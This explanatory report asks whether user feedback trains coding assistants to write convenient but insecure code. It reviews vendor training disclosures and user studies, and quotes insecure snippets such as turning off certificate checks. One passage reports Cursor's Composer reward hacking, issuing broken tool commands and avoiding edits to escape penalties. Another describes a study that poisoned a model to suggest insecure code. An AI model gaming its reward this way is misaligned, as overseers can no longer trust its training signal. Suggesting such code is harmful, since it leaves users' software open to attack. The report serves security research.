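# Does user feedback train coding assistants to write convenient but insecure code?

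## What is the concern, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Coding assistants use large language models to write or change source code for developers. Their makers can record whether developers accept, edit, delete or complain about each suggestion. Some makers use these records to train the next version of the model to produce more of what developers approved. The concern is that developers approve code because it works, but working code can still be vulnerable to attack. Training on approval might then push assistants towards convenient but insecure code.

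Take a developer who asks for a Python script that downloads the day's orders from a web service inside the company. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that vouches for its identity, and the script's networking library checks the signature against a list of authorities that the computer trusts. Many companies sign the certificates of their internal servers themselves. If the developer's computer does not have the company on its list, a plain request stops with an error. An assistant could offer either of two repairs:

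```python
requests.get(url, verify="/path/to/company-certificate.pem")
requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The upper line tells the library which certificate to trust, while the lower line turns the certificate check off. Both fetch the orders, but the lower one runs at once, while the upper one will not run until the developer has found the certificate file, perhaps by asking another team. The traffic is encrypted either way, but with the check off the script accepts any server that answers. Someone who controls a point on the route can therefore pose as the company's server, read the password the script sends and return altered orders (a man-in-the-middle attack). GitHub's *Request without certificate validation*, a rule for the company's code scanner CodeQL, labels the lower line unsafe and advises programmers never to write it.

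The developer's one hint is a warning that the underlying library prints when a program makes an unverified request, as urllib3's *Security* explains. The warning does not stop the script, and one more line of code silences it. In *Are insecure code completions a vulnerability?*, Larson (2026), who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, describes typing `import urllib3` and then `u` in the code editor PyCharm, whose completion plugin proposed that silencing line. Larson reported this to the editor's maker, JetBrains. Support staff there were unsure whether it counted as a vulnerability, according to the LWN.net news item *Larson*.

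After that, the developer will probably get no sign that the choice was a mistake, because the script keeps running and orders keep arriving even if someone intercepts the traffic. The flaw does reach finished software, whoever or whatever writes it. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, traced 7,375 snippets of faulty certificate-checking code to 3,944 apps and found that bypassing the check completely was widespread.

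### How companies build coding models, and what users send back

A company first pretrains the model, which means training it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of code and documentation. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, notes that such collections contain outdated interfaces and insecure practices, so a model has very likely been trained on many examples of `verify=False` before anyone uses it. The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

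In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the reward often comes from running tests. Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own models, describes one method used for its model Composer 2.5, which is to delete a feature from a codebase with many tests, have the model write the feature again, and use the tests as the reward. Such tests measure functional correctness, which is whether code does what somebody asked. Both versions of the script would pass a test that checks whether the orders arrive.

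Developers use the finished model in several forms. A completion continues the line at the cursor. A next edit suggestion proposes a change, often away from the cursor or in another file, which the developer accepts with Tab or dismisses with Escape. The developer can accept a whole series of changes by pressing Tab repeatedly. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined two editors with public source code and found that the prompt for the next suggestion includes recently viewed files and recent edits, even edits the developer had undone. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a larger task, and the developer judges the result.

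Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company treats as a judgement, such as accepting a suggestion or deleting it ten minutes later. Two measures of implicit feedback are acceptance rate, which is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept, and code retention, which is how much accepted code is still in the file or codebase after a set time.

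Code is insecure if it has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, even if it does what the user asked. Besides the missing certificate check, the standard example is SQL injection. In an example from He and colleagues, a registration page builds its database command by pasting the visitor's name between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by SQL, the language of database commands, can end the name early and make the database treat the rest as instructions. The safe version sends the command with placeholders and passes the name separately.

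Assistants do produce code that is open to SQL injection. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people programming tasks, and 33 of those people had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. According to the paper's text, 36% of answers to the database task were injectable with the assistant, compared with 7% without it. But the paper's summary table lists 21% for the group without the assistant, which would make the gap much smaller.

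### The four conditions

For user feedback to push assistants towards insecure code, four things have to hold together:

1. User signals influence the model.
2. Those signals miss security, or count against it.
3. Insecure code is sometimes the more convenient choice, meaning that it works at once and asks little of the user.
4. No other part of training or release cancels the effect.

Whether user signals reach the model is the easiest of these conditions to settle, because one company has published how it trains on them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves a version of its model to users, turns their responses into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor also reports a 28% higher accept rate for its completion model, Tab, after training on fresh user data.

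Whether user feedback reflects security depends on what users notice. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks: opening a secure connection to a server and obtaining a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Each developer used GitHub Copilot for only one of them. Every solution to the connection task worked, but none of the code that the researchers analysed for either task was fully secure. Of the 22 people who had Copilot for the connection task, only one disagreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The researchers had told everyone in advance that they would evaluate security, so developers probably pay less attention to it in ordinary work.

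Perry and colleagues describe a participant who received insecure code for signing messages, used the error messages to work out which import was missing, wrote tests for correctness, saw them pass and submitted the code. Any system that logged that session would have recorded a success. However, in the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 81.1% of developers had noticed security problems in next edit suggestions, and some of them presumably rejected those suggestions. Only 12.3% explicitly checked for such problems.

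In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, switching off the certificate check offered no convenience, because the researchers had installed the server's certificate on every machine and the default check passed. Three of the 44 developers switched it off anyway, one of them with Copilot. Most of the flaws were omissions. No developer checked that the name in the certificate matched the server, and none added the parameters that protect the Gmail authorisation against forged or intercepted requests. Omitting these steps is convenient because the code is shorter and nothing visibly breaks.

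The pull toward insecure code should be stronger when the check does get in the way. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, labelled Java answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and found that 355 of 505 posts about secure connections suggested insecure code. They write that many users voted for code that trusts every certificate mainly because it is simple and gets rid of connection errors. This is their interpretation, not something the voters told them, but it closely matches the choice in the orders script.

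The possibility that something else cancels the effect is the hardest to check from outside a company. The reward could include security. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a separate model to score each answer for vulnerabilities, and adds rewards for staying close to the original code's length and structure so that the model gains little by deleting the risky part. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) uses feedback from program analysis, which covers SQL injection and other weaknesses. A company could also test for security before release. Jackson and colleagues run each new version of Composer through evaluation suites to catch regressions. They don't mention a security test among these suites, but Cursor may still have one.

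Some correction may even come from users' own tools. A static analyser, a program that looks for likely flaws in code without running it, can flag `verify=False` in a developer's project. If the developer then removes the line, code retention registers the removal, so this implicit signal indirectly reflects security a little. An acceptance rate would miss the removal because it is recorded when the developer accepts the suggestion.

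### Blind signals and correlated signals

Two different claims tend to run together in discussions of this problem. Users may approve insecure answers just as often as secure ones, in which case their signal is blind to security. Or they may approve insecure answers more often, in which case the signal is correlated with insecurity. For a given request:

$$\text{blind:}\quad P(\text{approve} \mid \text{insecure}) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{secure})$$

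$$\text{correlated:}\quad P(\text{approve} \mid \text{insecure}) > P(\text{approve} \mid \text{secure})$$

Suppose pretraining leaves a model that writes `verify=False` in one answer out of ten. Training on a blind signal doesn't systematically favor or discourage the flaw, so the rate should stay near one in ten however many accepts the model is trained on, though it may drift for unrelated reasons. Feedback fails to correct the flaw in this case, but did not cause it. Training on a correlated signal selects for the flaw, and the rate climbs for as long as users approve flawed answers more often, even if the gap is small. The convenience condition matters mainly in this second case, because convenience is the most likely reason for the gap.

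The model must also be able to write both the secure and the insecure version, or feedback has nothing to select between. For some flaws, it can. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of the Copilot sessions and added a request to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, and the one case where the code trusted all certificates. It fixed only 42% of the missing name checks and none of the missing authorisation parameters. In the cases it fixed, Copilot was able to write the secure version but had not written it first, and training on approval can change which version comes first.

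The two examples in this section probably differ in how much approval they get. Switching off the certificate check saves the developer work, so it should get extra approval. Injectable SQL saves almost no work compared with the version that uses placeholders, and it works slightly less well, because the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien ends the name early and breaks the command. A developer who hits that error has a reason to reject the insecure code. User feedback may well reward some flaws and penalize others, and an average over all vulnerabilities could hide this.

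Stack Overflow provides evidence about human approval of code from before AI assistants. Fischer and colleagues found that askers had marked 38% of the secure posts and 37% of the insecure posts as accepted answers, so acceptance barely distinguished between them. Vote scores did not differ significantly either (p = 0.97). Insecure posts averaged 14 and secure ones 5, but a handful of very popular insecure posts could produce that gap. Insecure answers scored significantly higher only in a small group of posts about random numbers. These comparisons also span different questions, whereas the definitions above require holding the request fixed.

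*The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) reports that 192 developers searching for help with encryption tasks clicked on insecure examples more often than secure ones. The insecure examples also tended to appear near the top of the results, where people click anyway, so the clicks alone cannot show that developers preferred them. In a second study, with 218 developers, the researchers moved secure examples up the ranking. Participants who made greater use of the altered search engine submitted more secure and more functional code, so those developers, at least, seem to have had no attachment to insecure code.

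Jackson and colleagues, who train on user feedback, answer this concern by arguing that real users make reward hacking "harder for the model to get away with", because people with work to do will not put up with it. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend, and they give two examples from Cursor's model, Composer. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued a broken command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The engineers corrected the reward both times. They found the second problem because monitoring showed a fall in the share of responses with edits, and users can also see when an assistant stops editing. Neither that monitoring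 nor ordinary use reveals that code fails to check a certificate, so the argument is weakest for the kind of flaw at issue here.

### Which evidence exists

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, including users' acceptance of code suggestions in the reward for only one, and count the vulnerabilities in the code each copy writes. No public study has done this with acceptance data from ordinary users.

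The existing evidence is indirect. User studies and surveys show how people treat insecure suggestions, and Stack Overflow and search data show how developers treated insecure code from other sources. None of it shows what happens to a model trained on that behaviour. The study by Perry and colleagues is easy to over-read here, because Codex learned from public code, which can explain the injectable SQL in that experiment without any user feedback. Inferring a claim about training from such findings requires all four conditions to hold, and a high rate of vulnerabilities in an assistant's code does not by itself support any of them.

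Companies that train on user signals are in the best position to measure whether this training makes code less secure. In Cursor's own live comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also published a figure for response time, but none for vulnerabilities.

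## Which user signals do coding assistants collect, and how do they reach training?

When a developer presses Tab on a suggestion, the assistant's maker can log the event. What the log does to the next model depends on how the maker uses it. From the most direct use to the least, a company can treat users' reactions as:

- a reward, so that training makes accepted suggestions more likely;
- a source of training examples, so that the model learns to imitate what developers accepted or wrote;
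- material for a reward model, which is a second model that learns to predict what developers want and then scores the assistant's output;
- material for a filter, which hides suggestions that the developer would probably dismiss;
- a release test, in which the company gives a new model to some users and ships it if they accept more.

Filters and release tests don't change the model's weights, but filters affect which suggestions users can approve, and release tests determine which model everyone gets.

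### Reactions as a reward

Cursor's completion model, Tab, is the clearest case of a company using acceptance as the reward. Tab runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified reward that is positive when the developer accepts a suggestion, negative when the developer sees it but doesn't accept it, and zero when Tab shows nothing. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

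Cursor trains Tab on this reward with a policy gradient method. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. It chooses partly at random, so developers in similar situations see different suggestions, and each training step makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalized ones less likely. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ makes suggestion $a$ when the codebase is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. To raise the average reward $J$, the method moves the weights in the direction

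$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The gradient inside the brackets points towards weights that make suggestion $a$ more probable. The reward $R$ scales the step, and its sign determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one. What the developer knows about the code can affect the update only through $R$. If a developer accepts the line that turns off certificate checking, $R$ is positive and the update makes that line more likely in similar files. No other term in the formula reflects the fact that the script now accepts any server's certificate.

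The formula averages over suggestions from the current model, so Cursor needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model it is updating. Each update makes the old logs out of date, and Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the stated volume, Tab receives between 25 and 33 million requests in that time, though it shows a suggestion for only some of them and Cursor doesn't train on every user's data. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' judgements and release a new model only every few months. Cursor's process produced the Tab model with the 28% higher accept rate, which also makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor.

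Composer, Cursor's agent model, works on longer tasks, and users' reactions to it are messier. Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle that starts with software in the editor turning users' actions into signals. Cursor then converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and releases the new version if it passes the regression checks. Even with this on-policy data, the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

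Cursor has disclosed less about Composer's reward than about Tab's. The reward is based partly on the edits the model makes, but Cursor's post doesn't specify which user reactions count or how they are weighted. In Cursor's live comparison for Composer 1.5, more edits persisted in the codebase, users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Edit persistence and follow-up messages are plausible parts of the reward, but Cursor doesn't confirm that they are included.

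Composer currently receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the reward can reflect a crash or a failing test but usually not the findings of a security review. Cursor expects this delay to grow to several hours as agents take on longer tasks, and expects the feedback to become clearer because users will be judging a complete result. That helps security only if users look for security flaws. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer trained on a particular organisation's own interactions. A company with strict code review might then get a more secure assistant than a company with lax review, though Cursor has not described any such result.

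Most of Composer's documented training doesn't involve users. In Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model practises in simulated coding sessions and is rewarded for code that is correct, succinct and in line with software engineering principles. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, a penalty on length, and penalties for annoyances such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor chose these extra rewards to give developers a good experience, so they could teach the model to prefer convenient code even without data on which suggestions users accept. Security might come under "software engineering principles", but the report lists no separate test for vulnerabilities among its targeted evaluations, which cover ambiguous requests, instruction-following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions.

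Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method it calls textual feedback, in which the text comes from Cursor rather than from users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools after the model calls one that doesn't exist. Training then moves the model towards what it would have done with the hint. The announcement also credits the use of 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and doesn't mention users' reactions. Composer 1.5 therefore remains the best-documented case of an agent that learned from users' reactions.

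### Recorded sessions as training examples

A company can also fine-tune a model on recordings of developers at work. The model learns to reproduce what is recorded, so users' approval matters only if the company uses it to decide what to include. GitHub built the first versions of Copilot's next edit suggestions from such recordings. Its engineers first tried training on internal pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues review before they are merged. The resulting model tended to leave unfinished code alone, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model without this training. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, and fine-tuning on those produced its first model to outperform the ordinary ones.

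This switch may have had a drawback that GitHub doesn't discuss. Pull requests show code after reviewers have had a chance to catch flaws, while recorded sessions show code as developers type it. If a volunteer takes a shortcut and fixes it ten minutes later, the recording can include both the shortcut and the fix, but it probably won't include a fix made two days later in response to a reviewer's comment. In that case, a model trained on the sessions would learn the shortcut without the correction. How often this happened is unknown, and the volunteers may have been more careful than most developers.

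GitHub earlier relied on data from volunteers, but its policy since 24 April 2026 has been to train on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. The data may include outputs that the user accepted or modified, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, prompts, comments, file names and the code around the cursor. This list covers nearly all the explicit and implicit feedback a coding assistant can collect.

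The policy doesn't specify how GitHub uses accepted suggestions. Fine-tuning on them would teach the model to repeat them, including their flaws. Fine-tuning on the versions that developers modified might teach it to repair some of those flaws. GitHub could also use acceptance as a reward signal, as Cursor does for Tab. Any of these uses would fit the policy's wording, and their effects on security could differ considerably.

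In the same announcement, GitHub promises "more accurate and secure code pattern suggestions". As evidence that interaction data helps, it says it began training on data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, the year before and saw "meaningful improvements". The only improvement it names is higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. Acceptance rates count secure and insecure code alike, so the increase isn't evidence that suggestions became more secure. Training on interaction data could still improve security, since some developers fix flaws when they modify a suggestion, but GitHub offers no measurement of that.

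SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), now trains models on Cursor's data. Cursor and SpaceXAI began a partnership in April, and Cursor announced on 14 August 2026 that SpaceX had acquired it. Two days earlier, SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6, which is available to every Cursor user. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the model received supplemental training on anonymised Cursor workflow data to improve its coding, followed by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". In describing the training, SpaceXAI doesn't specify whether the workflow data records what developers accepted, or whether the human signals came from users or paid raters. The card also lists a cyber evaluation named SecureCodeReview. Judging by the name, it tests finding flaws in existing code, which is a different skill from writing code without them.

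SpaceXAI has also disclosed some of this in a European Union form, its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6. The company ticks "yes" for training on users' interactions with the model and on data from its other products. It used to disclose less, scoring zero for disclosure of which usage data it trains on in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index of how open AI developers are. But the answers on the form don't distinguish users' prompts from their decisions to accept suggested code, and that difference is crucial for this question. The next model, Grok 4.7, is a joint project of SpaceXAI and Cursor, and Cursor describes a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks for it.

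### Models that stand in for the user

Users react only to suggestions they have seen, so developers use a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest. This model usually learns from at least tens of thousands of comparisons in which people pick the best of several answers to the same request. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

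Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant for large codebases, argues in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) that this method suits chat better than code. Asking developers to choose between two options interrupts their work. Hired raters are slow, because one might need a whole day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label a single example. Augment instead records the repository, the state of the editor and the sequence of developers' edits, and trains its reward model on them. It reports that this improved accuracy on its own benchmark about as much as doubling the model's size.

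An edit history could in principle contain more information about security than a record that a developer accepted a suggestion. If a developer accepts a suggestion with `verify=False` and replaces that setting with the certificate path an hour later, the history contains both steps. Augment doesn't explain how its reward model turns edits into a score, so it is unclear whether the later repair would lower the original suggestion's score. The model would probably also learn from developers' shared mistakes. If most of them leave out the check that the server's name matches its certificate, it will probably score such code well for everyone, including the few developers who would have caught the omission.

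User feedback reaches GitHub's model for next edit suggestions less directly than it reaches Tab. GitHub says a large reasoning model grades each output against written criteria, including whether the edit is correct and whether the change is easy to read on the screen. User complaints influence training through GitHub's engineers, who revise the criteria as they discover new kinds of unhelpful edits.

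For ordinary completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a reward for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Quality means that the code compiles and follows the project's style, and relevance means that it stays on task. Helpful suggestions "reduce manual effort and prefer modern APIs", an API being the set of commands through which a program uses a library or service. The preference for modern APIs should discourage some insecure code, such as code that relies on outdated encryption protocols. But reducing manual effort is close to the definition of convenient code. Turning off a certificate check also reduces manual effort, so an automatic judge that applies the criterion literally might reward it. A company could therefore remove user data, including logged accepts, from its training and still reward convenient but insecure code.

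### Filters and release tests

According to Jackson and colleagues' post on Tab, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score to filter its suggestions, using 11 features that included the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance, but they don't know what GitHub trained it to predict. The features they name describe the situation, not the suggested code. A filter that used only such features would give a secure line and an insecure one the same score at the same spot, though it could make Copilot suggest more often in some kinds of files than in others.

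Filters can also look for flaws. On a page from 2024, GitHub states that it tests Copilot's suggestions for "obvious bugs and common security vulnerabilities", including SQL injection and cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in another visitor's browser). Such a filter also affects feedback, because developers can't accept suggestions they never see. If it catches a database command that is open to SQL injection, no one can accept that command, so training on accepts won't reinforce it. Developers can still accept flawed suggestions that the filter misses, just as they can accept any other suggestion.

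The remaining route is the choice of which model to ship. GitHub first checks whether a candidate's completions build and pass tests, has a separate language model score them, and lets its own developers try the candidate. It then runs an A/B test, giving some users the new model while the others keep the old one. GitHub measures acceptance, among other things, and ships a completion model only when the improvements are statistically significant in real use.

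GitHub writes that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could wrongly favour a high volume of simple, short suggestions. It doesn't say whether acceptance guided the training, the filter or the choice of release. It later began to measure accepted-and-retained characters, or how much suggested text stays in the developer's code. A newer model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

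Counting characters should weaken the pull towards code that is insecure because it omits a check. A routine that checks the server's name is longer than one that doesn't, so if developers accept and keep both equally often, the longer one scores higher. The measure does little to discourage `verify=False`, because the secure alternative is only a few characters longer and developers who don't have the certificate file at hand will reject it. Rewarding length also creates problems. GitHub had to correct an early version of its reinforcement learning that padded completions with comments.

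GitHub published A/B results for three releases of next edit suggestions in 2025. The table compares them with Cursor's figures for Tab. The last column is an estimate of the change in total accepted suggestions, calculated by multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate, assuming both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
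|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | not published | +1% |

In three of the four cases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. Much of the increase probably came from withholding suggestions that developers would have dismissed. GitHub confirms this for May, when it made the model less eager because developers had complained about too many suggestions. A higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that user approval has changed the code developers end up with. Withholding suggestions could still affect security a little. An unrequested suggestion to add a missing check is easy to dismiss as a distraction, and a model that learns to avoid dismissals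 may stop making it.

Release tests also select more coarsely than rewards do, because they compare whole models, while a reward attached to each suggestion can act on a single line. A flaw that appears about equally often in all the candidates therefore has almost no influence on which one wins. Over the summer, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and shipped none, because none was strong enough to replace the May model.

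### Whose reactions count

GitHub's 2026 policy excludes Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise accounts and any repository that an enterprise owns. Heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use the prompts, suggestions and snippets that pass through Copilot while an individual customer works in one. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says that opting out stops collection from that point on and also binds affiliates such as Microsoft. It also mentions filters that remove sensitive data from training material, but GitHub doesn't describe them as a check for vulnerable code.

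Business customers are left out of training, but their reactions are still recorded. For Business and Enterprise customers who use Copilot in an editor, Microsoft lists prompts and suggestions as "not retained", but keeps data on user engagement for two years and feedback for as long as its purpose requires. GitHub's descriptions of its A/B tests don't specify which accounts take part, so the suggestions that business users accept may still help GitHub decide which model to release.

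Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If the mode is off, Cursor may train on their code, prompts and editor actions. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, found the same wording in force on 9 September 2026, after SpaceX took over Cursor.

These rules exist to protect confidentiality, but they also affect whose feedback reaches training. Companies that pay for business accounts or insist on Privacy Mode are probably more likely than hobbyists to run static analysers and to have a second person review each change. In their codebases, a suggestion with a known flaw has a fair chance of being removed before release, and the removal would show up in code retention data. If their data stays out of training, more of the remaining feedback comes from people whose code nobody else checks. GitHub's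 use of data from Microsoft's own engineers has the opposite effect. None of the companies has published a breakdown of whose accepted suggestions it trains on, so the size of either effect is a guess.

### What the makers have disclosed

The table below covers products whose makers have described in some detail how they use user signals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, JetBrains and Cognition, which owns Windsurf, also make coding assistants and may also use such signals, though they are not in the table. Augment Code wrote in 2024 that OpenAI and Google show users of ChatGPT and Gemini two answers and train reward models on their choices, but it was describing other companies' chat products.

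| Product | User signal | Route | Stated security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and unaccepted suggestions | Reward | None stated |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | Responses to the agent's work; full list undisclosed | Reward; live comparison of versions | Regression tests before release; no security test named |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor workflow data and interactions with Grok; use of accepts undisclosed | Supplemental training; source of "human" rewards undisclosed | SecureCodeReview test listed |
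| Copilot completions | Acceptance rate; accepted-and-retained characters | Release test; any role in the training reward undisclosed | Filter for common vulnerabilities before display (2024) |
| Copilot next edit suggestions | Volunteers' editing sessions; acceptance and hide rates | Training examples; release test | None stated for training or release |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ data, from April 2026 | Accepted or modified outputs, ratings, prompts, surrounding code | Training, by an undisclosed method | None stated; GitHub promises more secure suggestions |
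| Augment Code completions (2024) | Edits by its own staff and by users who opted in | Learned reward model | None stated |

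## Do developers' accepts, ratings and kept code reflect security?

An accept can reflect a flaw only if the developer noticed it before pressing Tab. Lyu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on this for next edit suggestions. They tested what editors suggest and surveyed developers about how they check those suggestions.

Lyu and colleagues took insecure patterns from popular Java projects and built 410 coding situations in which an insecure suggestion was likely. In one kind of situation, a developer types a password into the code and undoes the edit, and the researchers check whether the next suggestion puts the password back. They ran every situation ten times on Zeta, the open model behind the Zed editor, and reproduced 120 of them by hand in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed. Averaged over twelve kinds of situation, 74% of Zeta's outputs and 78% of the four editors'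 outputs were insecure. In the password tests, the password came back in every Zeta run and in 90% of the tests on the editors. The researchers chose these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't show how often insecure suggestions appear in ordinary work.

The paper reports that insecure edits had a 69% "acceptance rate" after a run of good suggestions, but this figure measures how often the model produced insecure code, not how often developers accepted it. No developer took part in the test. The researchers gave Zeta a reconstructed editing history and checked whether its next database query was open to SQL injection, which it was in 69 of 100 runs. (In the commercial editors the figure was 85%.) A run of good suggestions may well make people less careful, but this test doesn't provide evidence of that.

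Two of the other situations involve suggestions that never appear. When a developer fixed one of several injectable queries, Zeta's jump to the next edit skipped other vulnerable queries in 90% of runs. In 43% of runs of another test, Zeta stopped making suggestions before the fix was complete. Developers can't accept or dismiss a suggestion they don't see, and the simplified reward that Cursor published for Tab gives a score of zero for showing nothing. Accept data therefore contains almost nothing about fixes that the assistant failed to propose.

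Lyu and colleagues surveyed people recruited through one large IT company and one American university, and kept 269 responses after an attention check. Of these, 64% came from professional developers. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so this group was probably more alert to flaws than most. Even so, 57.2% said they put functional logic first when checking a suggestion, while 12.3% explicitly checked security. Only 28.6% always reviewed suggestions thoroughly. More than half (55.0%) accepted code because it looked clean, and 37.9% accepted code without review to avoid typing something long. Leaving out a security check makes code look cleaner, so accepting code because it looks clean could favour some flaws.

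The 81.1% who had noticed insecure suggestions may still have missed most of them, because that figure counts anyone who had ever seen one.

### What developers accepted in experiments

Early experiments mostly compared people with and without an assistant. Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants, most of them students, five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with the assistant gave secure answers less often on four of the five. For encrypting and decrypting a message, 21% of their answers were correct and secure, compared with 43% for participants without it. For opening files only inside a permitted folder, 12% were secure, compared with 29%. When the researchers pooled all the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

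*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found much less harm. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, and half of them had completions from an OpenAI Codex model. The assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line of code stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance, 10% above the control group's rate, and its average was lower than the control group's.

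Several differences probably explain the disagreement. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing about a particular library, setting or check. People without the assistant had to look these up, and some found the secure method while searching. The flaws in the C program were mostly memory-handling mistakes, which students also make without an assistant. The control group averaged about two severe flaws per working function, which left little room for the assistant to make things worse. The measure also matters, because assisted students wrote more code, which lowers their rate of flaws per line. Per function, they had slightly more severe flaws than the control group (2.21 against 2.09). Perry and colleagues' C task also gave mixed results, which suggests that the kind of task matters more than who the participants are.

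*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how people react to a flawed suggestion. The researchers altered an open model to suggest insecure code for three Python tasks and did not tell the participants. Thirty professional developers, 12 of them working in security, took part in three groups of ten. One group described the code they wanted and received a whole snippet, another received completions as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. The table gives the share of each group whose finished code had the flaw, whether or not the flaw came from the tool.

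| Flaw in the finished code | Snippet tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Without a tool, nine out of ten developers wrote SQL that was vulnerable to injection, so the snippet tool couldn't make the results much worse. In the command task, where user input can run as an operating system command, eight of the ten developers without a tool were safe because they left a risky Python option off, which is its default. The insecure suggestion turned that option on. Assistants seem to do the most damage where developers would otherwise have relied on a safe default or found good documentation.

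Developers in the snippet group accepted the insecure suggestion in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the flaw. The tool was built to suggest only insecure versions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether developers would have accepted secure ones as often. But the high rates limit how much more often they could have accepted secure code. If 90% of developers accept an insecure snippet, the acceptance rate for a secure one can be at most ten percentage points higher.

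Two of the developers, both of whom worked in security, accepted insecure code because it got them past an error. Accepting code for this reason would bias feedback towards insecurity. One had chosen a secure encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the weak mode that the completion tool proposed. He also accepted the tool's fixed key after an error about key length, explaining that he "wasn't up for figuring out the key length". The other tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and a time limit, and settled for the tool's fixed key. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that even people who work in security will accept insecure code to get a program running.

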